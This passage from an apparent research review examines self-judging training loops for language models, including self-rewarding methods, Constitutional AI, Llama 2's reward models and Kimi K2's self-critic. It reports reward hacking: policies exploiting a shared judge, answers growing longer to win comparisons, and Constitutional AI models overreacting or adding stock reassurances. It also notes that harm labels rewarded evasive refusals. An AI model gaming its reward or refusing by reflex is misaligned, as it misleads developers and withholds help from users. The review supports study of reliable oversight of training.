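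In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025), two of the researchers labelled 200 comparisons drawn from every saved stage of a training run. They agreed with the judge on 75.5% and 75.0% of the comparisons, nearly as often as they agreed with each other (78.0%). However, the judge was a separate model, GPT-5-nano, used only to evaluate the policy and not to train it. The published figures also pool all stages of training, so agreement could have stayed near 75% throughout or fallen from 85% to 65%. Splitting the 200 comparisons into five stages would leave 40 in each, with a margin of error of about 13 points.

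*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) is the closest match to the missing study, although it involves no training. The researchers used one model as both the author and the judge of college application essays. The judge scored an essay from 1 to 10 against a written rubric and suggested changes, the author rewrote it, and the cycle ran five times. The researchers applied this to 23 essays written by people, in four settings, with GPT-3.5 and then with GPT-4. They hired 23 annotators with a background in the humanities, and three of them scored each version with the same rubric. The annotators received the essays in shuffled order and never saw two versions from the same sequence, so they could not favour a draft for being the later one.

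GPT-3.5 and the annotators gave the original essays similar scores. On the rewrites, GPT-3.5's scores climbed well above the human scores and stayed high when the human scores fell at the final rewrite. Both sets of scores kept rising only for grammar and punctuation. For depth, detail and style, the annotators saw either no further improvement after the first rewrite or a decline towards the end. GPT-4 also overrated its rewrites, but by less, and the human scores for its later drafts were rising.

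To find the cause, Pan and colleagues gave the same essays to a second copy of the judge that had not taken part in the editing and saw one essay at a time, as the annotators did. Its scores stayed close to the human ones, so the gap between judge and annotators was not simply due to GPT-3.5 being a lenient marker. The gap was also no longer statistically significant when the author and the judge saw different numbers of earlier drafts. It was clearest when both saw the same history, and it widened when that history was longer. Pan and colleagues suspect that a shared history leads the two roles to misread the rubric in the same way, so the author makes changes that only this judge would consider improvements.

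In the loops of Yuan and colleagues and of *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, the judge grades each answer without seeing earlier drafts or scores. This resembles the setup of the second copy in Pan and colleagues' experiment, whose scores stayed close to the human ones. But when the judge shares weights with the model it grades, training itself could make the two roles' errors more alike, as a shared conversation did for GPT-3.5. Pan and colleagues changed no weights, so their experiment cannot show whether this happens. Their method of collecting ratings would work equally well for a training loop, using each round's outputs instead of successive drafts.

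## Training experiments that check the self-judge against known answers

Human ratings of every round's outputs are expensive, but when a task has an answer key, researchers can measure a judge's errors on the policy's own outputs at every training step. They can also run each round's judge on a fixed benchmark such as RewardBench or RM-Bench, where the better answers are labeled. This is a weaker check because the policy did not write the answers.

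Neither check measures agreement with people on contested questions. A rater who disagrees with the answer key to an arithmetic problem is mistaken, but no key can settle a disagreement among raters about whether a reply to a person in distress is safe. Several of the methods count how often the policy reaches the same result, which works for numbers but not for essays, since no two essays match. The experiments can therefore show how errors build up in a loop, but not how large those errors would be for advice or safety.

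### Three measures of a biased loop

Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, study training loops in which a model answers each problem several times and is rewarded based on those answers. Under majority voting, an answer gets a reward of 1 if it matches the most common result and 0 otherwise. Under frequency reward, its reward is the share of answers that reached the same result. Unlike an LLM judge, the model does not read and grade answers under either method, but its own answers still determine the reward.

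Suppose a policy answers a problem eight times. Five answers share one wrong result, two are right, and one is wrong in another way.

| | Correct reward | Majority-vote reward | Frequency reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five answers with the same wrong result | 0 | 1 | 0.625 |
| Two right answers | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| One answer with another wrong result | 0 | 0 | 0.125 |
| Mean error over the eight answers | | 0.875 | 0.594 |

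The mean error, which Tan and colleagues call reward noise, is the average distance between the reward used in training and the correct one. For yes-or-no rewards, it equals one minus the raw agreement with the answer key, so the majority vote agrees with the key on only one of the eight answers. If the five matching answers had been right and the other three wrong, the noise would have been 0 under majority voting and 0.3125 under frequency reward. Majority voting therefore rewards every answer correctly when the policy's most common result is right, but is very inaccurate when that result is wrong.

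Policy-reward coupling measures how closely the reward follows the policy's own opinion:

coupling = 1 − average distance between the reward used and the reward that the policy's answers alone would give

In the example, coupling is 1 under both methods because only the policy's answers affect the reward. High coupling strengthens correct updates when the result the policy produces most often is right, but it strengthens wrong updates when that result is wrong, so the researchers track the two cases separately.

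Over-reward skew compares over-reward, where a wrong answer receives too much reward, with under-reward, where a right answer receives too little.

skew = (total under-reward / total over-reward) − (share of right answers / share of wrong answers)

The second fraction is the ratio we would expect if right and wrong answers were equally likely to get a mistaken reward. A negative skew means the errors lean towards over-reward. In the example, the majority vote under-rewards two answers and over-rewards five, a ratio of 0.40. There are two right answers and six wrong ones, a ratio of 0.33, so the skew is +0.07. The skew is slightly positive because the vote gave the wrong reward to both right answers but to only five of the six wrong ones.

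The skew can turn negative when the policy starts giving the same result in every answer to a problem. Suppose all eight answers to this problem have the same wrong result, while all eight answers to another problem are right. The vote then over-rewards eight answers and under-rewards none, so the skew for the two problems together is −1.

Frequency reward is less noisy than majority voting when the majority is wrong, but in the example both methods push the policy towards the wrong result with nearly the same force. This is because the training method subtracts the average reward for the problem and divides by the standard deviation. Each answer with the shared wrong result ends up at +0.77 under majority voting and +0.76 under frequency reward, and each right answer at −1.29 and −1.07. This similarity may explain why frequency reward did no better than majority voting in most of the experiments.

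### Errors added on purpose

To find out which of these biases causes the damage, Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba, on 375,000 synthetic arithmetic problems. Each problem had one to three operations on integers of two to six digits. They generated new problems so that the model could not have memorized the answers. They also checked that random rewards did not improve the model's accuracy, which ruled out the possibility that any training at all would.

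The researchers corrupted correct rewards in three ways. They flipped rewards at random to raise the noise, changed the balance between over-reward and under-reward, and tied the rewards to the policy's current predictions to raise the coupling.

More noise slowed learning and lowered the final accuracy, and enough noise made training collapse. At the same level of noise, over-reward did more harm than under-reward, because it pushes the policy towards wrong answers while under-reward weakens the push towards right ones. Errors that depended on the policy's own predictions also did more harm than the same amount of unrelated error. A self-judge can therefore do more harm than an independent rater with the same error rate.

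In a follow-up experiment, they repaired a loop that used majority voting. Without repairs, the model reached 57.6% accuracy on the arithmetic test.

| Rewards corrected during training | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 57.6% |
| 10% of over-rewards | 66.6% |
| 30% of over-rewards | 75.4% |
| 50% of over-rewards | 83.1% |
| All over-rewards | 96.0% |
| All under-rewards | 74.8% |

Correcting 30% of the over-rewards helped about as much as correcting every under-reward. Over-rewards also made up most of the errors, so this comparison doesn't separate how common they are from how much harm each one does. But in the experiment with equal noise, over-rewards also seemed to do more harm. A developer who can get only a few human checks therefore has a reason to use more of them on answers the judge approved than on answers it rejected.

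### A vote among several models

As a remedy, Tan and colleagues propose reinforcement learning with ensembled rewards (RLER), which replaces the single self-judging model with two or more copies.

1. Each copy answers the problem several times, and all the answers go into one pool.
2. The reward mixes a majority vote with a frequency reward, both calculated over the whole pool. The more confident the pool is in its favourite result, the more weight the majority vote gets.
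3. If confidence is low, the procedure trains on fewer of the answers with the favourite result and gives rarer results more of a chance.
4. Each copy trains on different problems, which helps to keep their opinions apart.
5. After training, the researchers merge the copies into one model.

Suppose a second copy answers the problem from the example eight times, getting it right six times and giving the first copy's wrong result twice. The pool then has eight right answers, seven with the shared wrong result and one other. If we ignore an adjustment for word-level confidence, the pool's confidence is 0.5, so right answers receive a reward of 0.75 and the shared wrong result receives 0.22. If the second copy had made the same mistake as often as the first, the vote would still have rewarded the wrong result.

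The researchers tested the method on arithmetic, competition mathematics and MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test that covers 14 subjects.

| Source of the reward | Arithmetic, 1.5B model | Competition mathematics, 7B model | MMLU-Pro, 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 41.5% | 25.7% | 48.7% |
| LLM judge | 48.3% | 13.4% | 52.8% |
| Majority vote | 57.4% | 33.0% | 54.1% |
| Best earlier self-rewarding method | 60.4% | 35.3% | 54.8% |
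| Ensemble (RLER) | 71.5% | 37.5% | 55.1% |
| True answers | 93.2% | 38.9% | 56.4% |

On competition mathematics, the ensemble scored 2.2 percentage points higher than the best earlier self-rewarding method (a relative difference of 6.2%) and 1.4 points lower than training on true answers (3.6%). It achieved 89% of the improvement that training on true answers produced there, but only 58% on arithmetic.

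The LLM judge most closely resembles the judges in Yuan and colleagues' self-rewarding loop, and its results were the least predictable. Training with it improved accuracy on arithmetic and MMLU-Pro but roughly halved it on competition mathematics. Training Llama-3.1-8B with it on another mathematics collection also lowered accuracy, from 13.5% to 10.9%. Overall, the judge's rewards followed the policy's confidence less closely than majority-vote rewards did, but they could still follow it closely on wrong answers, where doing so is harmful.

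Self-rewarding also made the model's answers less varied. Before training, the arithmetic model solved 89.2% of the test problems at least once in 16 attempts. That share fell to 60.2% with majority voting and 75.8% with the ensemble, but rose to 95.5% with true answers. On many problems, the self-rewarded models had stopped producing the right answer, so a judge in the next round would have had no correct answer to select.

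The ensemble made training steadier. On competition mathematics, the standard deviation of accuracy around the best checkpoint (saved version of the model) was 5.7 points with majority voting and 1.4 points with the ensemble. Large swings between checkpoints are a practical problem because a developer without an answer key can't tell which checkpoint is best.

Copies of one model still share many mistakes. The vote's accuracy advantage over the average copy peaked at 4.9 points and fell to 2.1 by the end of training. When the vote was wrong, the selection step reduced the reward noise only from 0.655 to 0.505. An ensemble of more distantly related models might share fewer mistakes, but the researchers did not test one.

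### Judges that contradict themselves

Without an answer key, a developer can still check whether a judge contradicts itself. *CREAM* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2024) compares the rankings of successive versions of a self-judge. This self-judge calculates a reward for each answer rather than writing a grade. The reward is the log-probability that the current model gives the answer minus the log-probability that the initial model gave it, so an answer scores highly if training has made it more probable.

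After the first round of the standard self-rewarding loop with Llama-3, the updated model and its predecessor ranked the same five answers to each prompt. Their rankings had an average Kendall's tau of −0.22, which means they put about 61% of the pairs of answers in opposite orders. They picked the same best and worst answers for only 3% of prompts, compared with 5% expected from random rankings. Those two answers form the training pair, so the loop was training on preferences that the next version of the model would usually not repeat.

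CREAM weights its training labels by how much the two rankings agree. If they put 73% of pairs in the same order, training gives 73% of the weight to the judge's preferred order and 27% to the reverse. The researchers tested the method on five tasks with answer keys, covering science, everyday social situations and school mathematics. They compared it with an external reward that combined a separate reward model with the tasks' answer labels.

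| Average accuracy | Before self-judged training | After 1 round | After 2 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, self-judge | 49.4% | 48.0% | 40.1% |
| Llama-2, CREAM | 49.4% | 48.8% | 50.5% |
| Llama-2, external reward | 49.4% | 58.9% | 59.4% |
| Llama-3, self-judge | 80.2% | 81.0% | 80.7% |
| Llama-3, CREAM | 80.2% | 81.7% | 83.4% |
| Llama-3, external reward | 80.2% | 83.1% | 82.1% |

Llama-2 improved by 10 points with the external reward, so it could learn from these prompts, but training on its own labels made it worse. Llama-3 stayed roughly level under the same procedure, probably because it was a better judge to begin with. CREAM prevented Llama-2's collapse but hardly improved the model, because down-weighting doubtful labels doesn't supply the correct ones. Even with CREAM, the judge ranked at most 70% of labelled pairs correctly.

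A model can contradict itself within a single round. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* compares a model's gradings with the reward implied by how training changed the probabilities it assigns to responses, the same kind of reward that CREAM uses. In a self-rewarding loop with the open-weight model Mistral-7B, the two disagreed on 48% to 52% of pairs in every round, about the rate expected by chance.

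The same study followed a self-judged loop that started from the instruction-tuned version of Mistral-7B.

| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length-controlled win rate | 23.52% | 26.74% | 24.82% | 24.01% |
| Raw win rate | 16.14% | 26.09% | 27.20% | 28.44% |
| Average answer length | 1,549 | 1,916 | 2,446 | 2,871 |
| School mathematics | 49.43% | 50.04% | 50.64% | 49.81% |

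The win rates come from GPT-4's comparisons of answers to 805 prompts from AlpacaEval 2.0. The raw rate kept rising as the answers got longer, but the length-adjusted rate fell from 26.74% to 24.01% after the first round. That fall would be within the margin of error of about four points if the two sets of comparisons were independent. The mathematics scores barely changed, so a developer who checked only the mathematics answers would have missed the growth in length.

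RewardBench's fixed labels allowed a more direct check of the judge. When grading answers, the basic Mistral model picked the better one about 50% of the time and the instruction-tuned version about 60%, even with ties excluded. The judge was more accurate on pairs where its two rewards agreed. The study's proposed fix, Self-Consistent Internal Rewards (SCIR), trains the two rewards to agree and trains the policy only on pairs where they do. Over the training rounds, the instruction-tuned model's accuracy on agreed pairs rose with SCIR and gradually fell in the ordinary loop. SCIR also raised that model's length-controlled win rate from 22.1% to 35.0%, though GPT-4 again decided the wins.

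### A judge that improved over ten rounds

A judge can also learn from labels that don't depend on its own verdicts. *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) jointly trained a challenger to write difficult tasks, a solver to answer them, and a judge to score the answers. The challenger and solver started from Qwen3-4B-Base. The judge was a separate reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, already trained on preference data, so the loop isn't strictly self-judging.

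The judge trained on equal numbers of two kinds of answer pair. In the first, the solver's answer is labeled better than the challenger's, because only the solver has trained to answer well. In the second, an answer that the models assembled from solutions to smaller subtasks is labeled better than the solver's direct answer. The judge's scores do not determine either label.

According to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, which compared the answers in both display orders, little more than half of the judge's first training labels were correct. Claude chose the solver's answer over the challenger's in 87.9% of decided cases in the first round, but in about 66% later. It chose the assembled answer in 21.1% of cases in the first round and in roughly 70% to 80% towards the end.

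The judge's average accuracy on RM-Bench still rose in every round, from 92.61% to 93.95% after ten rounds. Most of the improvement came from hard pairs, in which the worse answer has the more elaborate style.

| RM-Bench accuracy | Before training | After 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Easy pairs (the better answer is more elaborate) | 97.40% | 96.66% |
| Hard pairs (the worse answer is more elaborate) | 85.08% | 89.85% |
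| Safety | 98.69% | 98.79% |
| Average | 92.61% | 93.95% |

The judge had apparently learned to rely less on polish. Repeated selection tends to amplify preferences such as a preference for polish. The judge's safety score started so high that the benchmark could hardly have shown an improvement.

Chu and colleagues also ran the loop with the judge frozen. For three rounds, the solver improved about as much as it did with an updated judge, but then it levelled off. It finished at 52.7% on tasks with checkable answers, compared with 54.4% when the judge was updated, and at 16.4 on open-ended tasks, compared with 20.8. Updating the judge therefore seems to have helped the solver, particularly on open-ended tasks. But LLMs scored those tasks, and nobody measured the judge's accuracy on the solver's new answers.

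### Better training scores without transfer

Accurate rewards don't guarantee a better model. In *Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation*, Batjargal and Tomuro (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Coder-3B-Instruct to write short programs, with rewards based on unit tests. One version learned only from those rewards. The other also trained on its earlier attempts, learning to pick the better of two programs and to repair failed ones. Writing, comparing and repairing programs all used the same small set of trainable weights.

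With the additional training, the pass rate on training problems rose from 59.3% in the first round to 69.6% in the sixth. On HumanEval, a separate set of 164 programming problems, it fell from 79.9% to 77.4%, below the 79.6% measured before any training. Measured by KL divergence, the model had moved about 34 times as far from its starting point after five rounds as the model that learned only from test results. Its training answers shrank from 185 tokens (word fragments) to 86 by the sixth round.

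The experiment did not test how accurately the model judges, and the model's verdicts never set the rewards, so the results are not direct evidence about judge drift. They do suggest that teaching one model both to write and to evaluate can interfere with the writing. However, most of the additional training was on repair, and it also meant more updates. Batjargal and Tomuro ran each condition only once and do not claim that the differences in pass rates are statistically significant.

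### What separates the loops that improved

The evidence is strongest for the source of the labels, because two studies each varied it within a single experiment. Replacing Llama-2's own rewards with external ones raised its final accuracy from 40.1% to 59.4%. In the arithmetic experiment, replacing one model's majority vote with an ensemble's accounted for 10.2 points of the full method's 14.1-point gain in accuracy. J-Zero fits the same pattern, since its judge learned from labels that its own scores did not determine.

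The judge's initial skill probably matters too. Llama-2 and Llama-3 went through the same self-rewarding procedure, but only Llama-2 collapsed. The self-judges based on Mistral were right on 50% to 60% of RewardBench pairs, while J-Zero began with a judge that was right on over 92% of RM-Bench comparisons. The benchmarks differ, so the figures are not directly comparable, but a judge close to chance gives the policy little to learn from. Chu and colleagues found that updating a smaller judge from the same series also helped, but they did not test a judge that started out poor.

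Whether the judge is frozen or updated does not by itself explain the results. In J-Zero, an updated judge led to a better policy than a frozen one, but the Llama-2 self-judge also changed with every round, and its policy got worse. Updating seems to help when the new labels contain information the judge lacks, and to do harm when they only repeat its own judgments. J-Zero also kept the judge's weights separate from the policy's, unlike the code experiment, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of sharing weights. A direct test would train the same policy with a judge that shares its weights, a separate judge that is updated, and a frozen judge, and would give both updated judges the same labels.

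For contested questions, it is hard to find labels that are independent of the judge. Most advice has no unit tests or answer key, and a vote among copies of one model may only confirm a mistaken view of what is safe that they all share. J-Zero's method of building pairs extends to open-ended tasks, but it assumes that a more thorough answer is better. That assumption fails for a harmful request, where breaking the task into parts and answering each one could make the reply more dangerous.

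## Developers' accounts of judging their own training data

Companies that train large chatbots also lack independent labels for advice and other open-ended tasks, and a few have described how they dealt with this. Their reports explain how they built a particular model but rarely include a second run with a different judge, so they are better evidence of which human checks a company made than of how the judge affected the result.

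### Labels from written principles

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) is an early account from Anthropic, the company behind Claude. It describes training a chatbot to avoid harmful answers without any human labels of harm. Instead, the researchers wrote 16 principles and had models apply them.

In the first stage, a model trained only to be helpful answered prompts designed to provoke harmful replies. It then criticized its reply under a randomly drawn principle and rewrote it, doing this four times in all. The researchers fine-tuned a pretrained model on the rewrites, along with ordinary helpful answers.

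1. The fine-tuned model writes two answers to a harmful prompt.
2. A judge reads the conversation, one principle and the two answers, labelled A and B. One principle asks which answer a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give.
3. The probabilities that the judge gives to "A" and "B", rescaled to sum to 1, become the training label.
4. A preference model, which scores single answers, learns from these labels and from human labels for helpfulness.
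5. Reinforcement learning trains the fine-tuned model to earn high scores from the preference model.

The judge was usually a pretrained model from Anthropic's own series, so it was related to the policy. It labelled 182,831 comparisons for harmlessness, and people labelled 135,296 for helpfulness, so 57% of the labels came from the judge. The judge labelled all its pairs in one round before reinforcement learning began, and the preference model then stayed fixed while the policy changed. Bai and colleagues suggested updating the preference model with new AI labels as the policy changed, which would have made the procedure a self-judging loop, but they left that to future work.

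Even with a single round, the policy learned to exploit the scorer. After too much training, it answered harmful questions too harshly or added stock reassurances that the user was "valid, valued, and cared for". Bai and colleagues recognized this as the overoptimization that Gao and colleagues had measured. Rewording the principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help, though Bai and colleagues judged this by reading answers and gave no figures.

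Bai and colleagues also found that many of the critiques from the first stage were inaccurate or overstated, although the rewrites were generally less harmful than the originals. In one published example, about stealing from a grocery store, the model wrote in its second critique that the reply was perfect. In its third, it wrote that the reply should mention that theft is illegal, which the reply already did. A plausible written reason is therefore weak evidence that a judge has understood an answer.

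### Calibrated labels and clamped labels

Bai and colleagues kept the judge's probabilities as labels because this worked much better than rounding them to 0 or 1. They attributed the difference to the judge being fairly well calibrated, in the narrow sense that its probabilities roughly matched how often it was right.

The research team checked the judge's calibration on comparison questions that the team had written and ranked for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. It had 221 older questions, on which its models now scored well over 90%, and wrote 217 harder ones, mostly about subtle harms. The team found the judge's probabilities "reasonably well-calibrated". But even with all 438 questions, a plot with ten confidence bins would have about 44 questions in each, and a bin with 70% accuracy would have a margin of error of about 14 points. The test could therefore have exposed only severe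 overconfidence. It also measured agreement with the researchers' own view of a good answer, on text that the model being trained had not written.

The judge's probabilities were no longer well calibrated when it reasoned step by step before answering. It usually named the better answer in its reasoning, then gave that answer a probability close to 1. Policies trained on these labels gave more extreme responses. The researchers therefore clamped the probabilities, replacing anything above 60% with 60% and anything below 40% with 40%. A range of 20% to 80% had helped slightly, and the narrower range helped more.

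The usual formula for preference models shows why clamping matters. The gap between two answers' scores that best fits a label p is

score gap = log(p / (1 − p))

A 99% label corresponds to a reward gap of 4.6, and a 60% label to a gap of 0.4. Clamping a 99% label to 60% keeps the judge's ranking but shrinks the gap by a factor of about eleven, so the model is trained less strongly towards whatever the judge strongly favours. Clamping also discards information, because verdicts of 65% and 99% both become 60%. If the judge is right more than 60% of the time, the clamped labels are underconfident. The researchers chose the range because the resulting model behaved better, and did not fit it to human ratings.

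### Where crowdworkers came in

Crowdworkers wrote 42,496 of the harmful prompts and the 135,296 helpfulness prompts used in the first stage, and they supplied the helpfulness labels. Models wrote the additional prompts for reinforcement learning. To test the results, crowdworkers talked to pairs of models and chose the better reply at each turn. They made 10,274 comparisons for helpfulness and 8,135 for harmlessness across 24 saved versions of the models. On harmlessness, they preferred the models trained with AI labels to the model trained on human labels of harm.

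That result is less favourable to AI labels than it looks, because the instructions to raters had changed. When Anthropic collected the human labels of harm, workers chose the less harmful answer, which rewarded evasive replies such as "I can't answer that". For the new tests, Anthropic told workers to prefer an answer that explained its objection over an equally harmless evasion. Bai and colleagues think this change probably lowered the scores of the model trained on the earlier human labels. Anthropic had also switched to a different supplier of workers.

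The crowdworkers in these tests rated the policy's answers, so their ratings provide little information about the judge's individual verdicts. The main text doesn't report how often crowdworkers agreed with the judge on the pairs it labelled for training. A supplementary test came closer to measuring this agreement by having models classify 254 conversations as harmful or ethical. Two people had rated each conversation, and the researchers kept only those that both had placed at the same end of the scale. This excluded borderline cases, where a judge is most likely to disagree with people.

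### Llama 2 and the need for fresh human comparisons

Meta collected human judgments throughout training. *Llama 2* (2023), its report on the models of that name, describes a reward model that started as a copy of the chat model, with a new output layer that returned a score, and was trained on over a million human comparisons. Meta chose this design so that the reward model would have the chat model's knowledge, because it worried that a reward model with less knowledge might favor invented facts.

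Meta collected human comparisons in weekly batches. Annotators wrote a prompt, compared two answers and said how strongly they preferred one of them. Before each new round of tuning, Meta collected new comparisons of answers from the latest models, because a reward model's accuracy "can quickly degrade" when the chat model starts to write answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. The reward model therefore kept receiving human labels for current outputs over five successive versions of the chat model. The self-judging loops in academic experiments did not receive such labels.

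Meta also held out 1,000 comparisons from every batch to test the reward models. The report gives separate results for safety and helpfulness, and breaks them down by how strongly the annotator preferred the chosen answer.

| Annotator's preference | Safety model's accuracy on safety comparisons | Helpfulness model's accuracy on helpfulness comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 94.3% | 80.7% |
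| Better | 76.3% | 67.5% |
| Slightly better | 65.7% | 60.9% |
| Negligibly better, or unsure | 55.3% | 54.7% |
| All comparisons | 64.5% | 63.2% |

On the same two test sets, GPT-4 chose the human favourite 58.1% and 58.6% of the time. The overall figures are low partly because people were also unsure about some of the comparisons, so accuracy depends on the mix of comparisons. For example, a safety test might have equal numbers in the four categories, and a later one might have 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, because the policy's answers have become more alike. The safety model's accuracy would then fall from 73% to 67% even if the model had not changed.

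A test set of 1,000 comparisons is large enough to detect a drop of about six points from one batch to the next. But the published accuracies pool the test sets from all batches, so they don't show whether agreement fell between batches. The report shows that accuracy rose as reward models trained on more of the weekly data, which is evidence that the new labels helped. It doesn't include a reward model that received no new labels, so it doesn't show how much worse one would do without them.

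In a second check, on absolute scores, Meta had three annotators rate answers on a seven-point scale. It found the reward scores "well calibrated" with their ratings overall, in the broad sense of the phrase. To guard against overoptimization, Meta also scored answers with a more general reward model trained on public data, and saw no divergence between the two models' scores. It suspected that the repeated updates had helped to prevent divergence.

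### A safety threshold that missed almost half

During reinforcement learning, an answer counted as unsafe if the safety model scored it below 0.15. On the human-labelled safety test set, this threshold had a precision of 0.89 (89% of the answers it flagged were unsafe) and a recall of 0.55 (it caught 55% of the unsafe answers).

The reward for those answers depended on the prompt. If Meta had tagged the prompt as likely to provoke unsafe replies, the reward was the answer's safety score, so a poor score still lowered it. On other prompts, the reward for an answer that cleared the threshold was its helpfulness score alone, so an unsafe answer that cleared it could still earn a high reward.

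The precision figure also depends on how common unsafe answers are. In Meta's safety data, both answers were unsafe in 35% of comparisons and only one was unsafe in 18%, so 44% of all answers were unsafe. If the test set had the same mix, the threshold wrongly flagged about 5% of safe answers. If 2% of answers in ordinary traffic were unsafe and the error rates stayed the same, only about one flag in six would be correct.

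Meta excluded any of these human comparisons in which the annotator had preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one, reasoning that people would prefer safer answers. The reward model therefore learned from, and agreed with, a filtered set of human judgments.

### Three views of the same chat model

Meta used its reward models to evaluate Llama 2 as well as to train it. To save money, it first compared candidate versions by their reward scores and kept human evaluation for the major ones. It recognized that a reward model could be biased towards a chat model trained to maximise its scores, so it also used GPT-4 to compare Llama 2's answers with ChatGPT's. Llama 2 did less well under GPT-4 than under the reward models, but its latest version still had a win rate above 60%.

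Human raters favored the largest Llama 2 model less than GPT-4 did. On about 4,000 prompts, with three raters each, the model won 36% of its comparisons with ChatGPT, tied 31.5% and lost about 32.5%, for a win rate of 53% excluding ties. The two tests used different prompts, so the gap can't be attributed to GPT-4 alone, but it is a reason not to treat a second model as a replacement for human raters.

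The raters also disagreed with one another. Their agreement, measured by Gwet's AC2 (a version of AC1 for ordered scales), ranged from 0.37 to 0.55. It was lowest when two models had similar win rates, which is likely in late rounds of training.

### Kimi K2 as its own critic

*Kimi K2* (2025), a technical report from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes a loop much closer to that of Yuan and colleagues. Kimi K2 is an open-weight model with about a trillion parameters. For mathematics, code and other tasks with checkable results, programs and answer keys supplied most of the rewards. For creative writing and open-ended questions, the model compared its own answers.

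The developers first trained the judge, which the report calls the critic, on public and in-house preference data. During reinforcement learning, the policy wrote several answers to each prompt, and the critic ranked them by comparing pairs under a set of rubrics. Some rubrics described the assistant's general values, some were meant to prevent reward hacking, and Moonshot's data team wrote others for particular kinds of instruction. The critic could weigh a rubric against its own judgment unless the developers had made it mandatory.

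Moonshot also updated the critic throughout training, using objective results from the policy's answers to checkable prompts. The aim was for the critic to "recalibrate" as the policy changed and to apply what it learned from checkable tasks to subjective ones. The report calls both the policy and the critic K2 but refers to updating the critic, so it is unclear whether the two shared weights at every step.

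A good argument for this design is that the critic sees the policy's current answers, including confident, well-written ones that turn out to be wrong. If the critic favoured a confident tone, mathematics problems would expose that bias and the updates could reduce it. J-Zero's judge improved in a similar way, by training on labels that its own scores had not determined.

The argument is weaker for preferences that never affect a checkable answer. An answer key for mathematics can't correct a critic that overrates flattery or underrates a warning in medical advice. Moonshot says the self-critic is meant to improve qualities including safety, helpfulness and creativity. It claims that the design produces transfer from checkable to subjective tasks, but the report's account of post-training gives no figure for the critic's agreement with people on any of these qualities, before or after the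 updates.

Other parts of Moonshot's training recipe may have limited the damage from a biased critic. The company set a maximum length for each type of task and penalized answers that exceeded it, which would restrain a model whose critic favoured long answers. It also mixed hand-selected examples into reinforcement learning to stop the model from forgetting them. In the theory of repeated filtering, mixing in outside data like this limits how far outputs drift.

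The self-critic was one of several graders. To teach K2 to use software tools, Moonshot simulated tasks with more than 20,000 invented tools and over 3,000 real ones. An LLM judge compared each attempt with a rubric, and Moonshot kept only the attempts that passed for training. For programming tasks, Moonshot added real environments where it could test whether the code worked. LLM or human judges filtered the model's other example answers, but Moonshot doesn't state in the report how these judges divided the work or how often they agreed.

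Users later ranked K2 fifth overall on LMSYS Arena, where people compare anonymous chatbots, based on more than 3,000 votes. These human judgments of open-ended answers show that the finished model appealed to users. It is unknown how much the critic contributed to that appeal, because checkable tasks, filtered examples and hand-selected data also shaped the model.

### Recent system cards

Since Constitutional AI, Anthropic has described its training mostly in system cards, the documents that companies publish about a model's abilities and risks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 lists reinforcement learning from human feedback and from AI feedback among the techniques used. Its account of training doesn't identify the model that gave the feedback or the share of labels it supplied. The section on crowdworkers says they choose between answers, evaluate safety and try to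 provoke bad behaviour. Any of these tasks could involve checking an AI judge, but the section doesn't say whether they do.

The card also lists a self-preference evaluation. This tests the model Anthropic was about to release, which may not be the model that judged its training data. A released model with no bias towards its own answers could have learned from a judge that favored its own.

Public descriptions of newer models mention data written by AI. Anthropic says in its Transparency Hub that the training data of Claude Opus 4.7, released in April 2026, includes synthetic data "generated by other models", and it lists deduplication and classification as filters. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* card, from June 2026, also lists synthetic data. If the other models were earlier versions of Claude, and a Claude model also decided which of their outputs to keep, then each release would be one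 round of a slow loop in which Claude judges its own training data. The descriptions aren't detailed enough to show whether this happens. "Classification" could mean anything from a small spam filter to an LLM that grades every document.

Companies also differ in how much they publish. In *GPT 5.5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found OpenAI's card for that model "stingy" compared with Anthropic's long documents, though he was comparing the cards as a whole, not their treatment of graders. Lambert (2026) writes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that cutting-edge research is often hidden inside large technology companies.

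### From the finished model back to its judge

The phrase "reinforcement learning from AI feedback" covers very different arrangements. In Constitutional AI, it meant that a judge related to the model being trained labelled one batch of answers before reinforcement learning began. It could also mean that a judge sharing weights with that model grades every answer for months. An outsider can't tell which experiments on self-judging apply without knowing which model judged, whether it changed, and how developers used its verdicts to select the training data.

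A good final model doesn't show that the judge agreed with human raters either. Suppose people would accept 90% of a policy's answers, and two judges each pass 95% of those. If the first judge also passes 20% of the bad answers and the second passes 80%, bad answers make up about 2% of the data the first selects and about 9% of the data the second selects. The first judge is far better at catching bad answers, but a developer who trains on either set could still end up with a model that people like, especially if human labels and checkable tasks make up the rest of the training.

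Published accounts are also a selective sample. A developer whose judge drifts badly may notice that the answers are getting worse, go back to an earlier version and release a model that shows no sign of the failure. Meta reports a small case of this sort, in which people reading the output of the third version of Llama 2 noticed that it had become worse at writing rhymes. Meta then added the best answers from earlier versions to the training data. Problems that are harder to notice might never be reported. Bai and colleagues raised a related concern about their own method, which reduces the need for human feedback and so makes it easier to deploy systems that people have not thoroughly tested and observed.

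## Evidence on safety-relevant content

When a model judges its own safety-relevant training data, a few mistakes can matter more than its average agreement with human raters. Suppose the model writes 10,000 answers, 100 of them unsafe. As judge, it catches 80 of the unsafe answers and wrongly rejects 5% of the safe ones, or 495 answers. The model can replace those 495 by writing more, but the 20 unsafe answers that pass go into the training data, and the next version learns from them.

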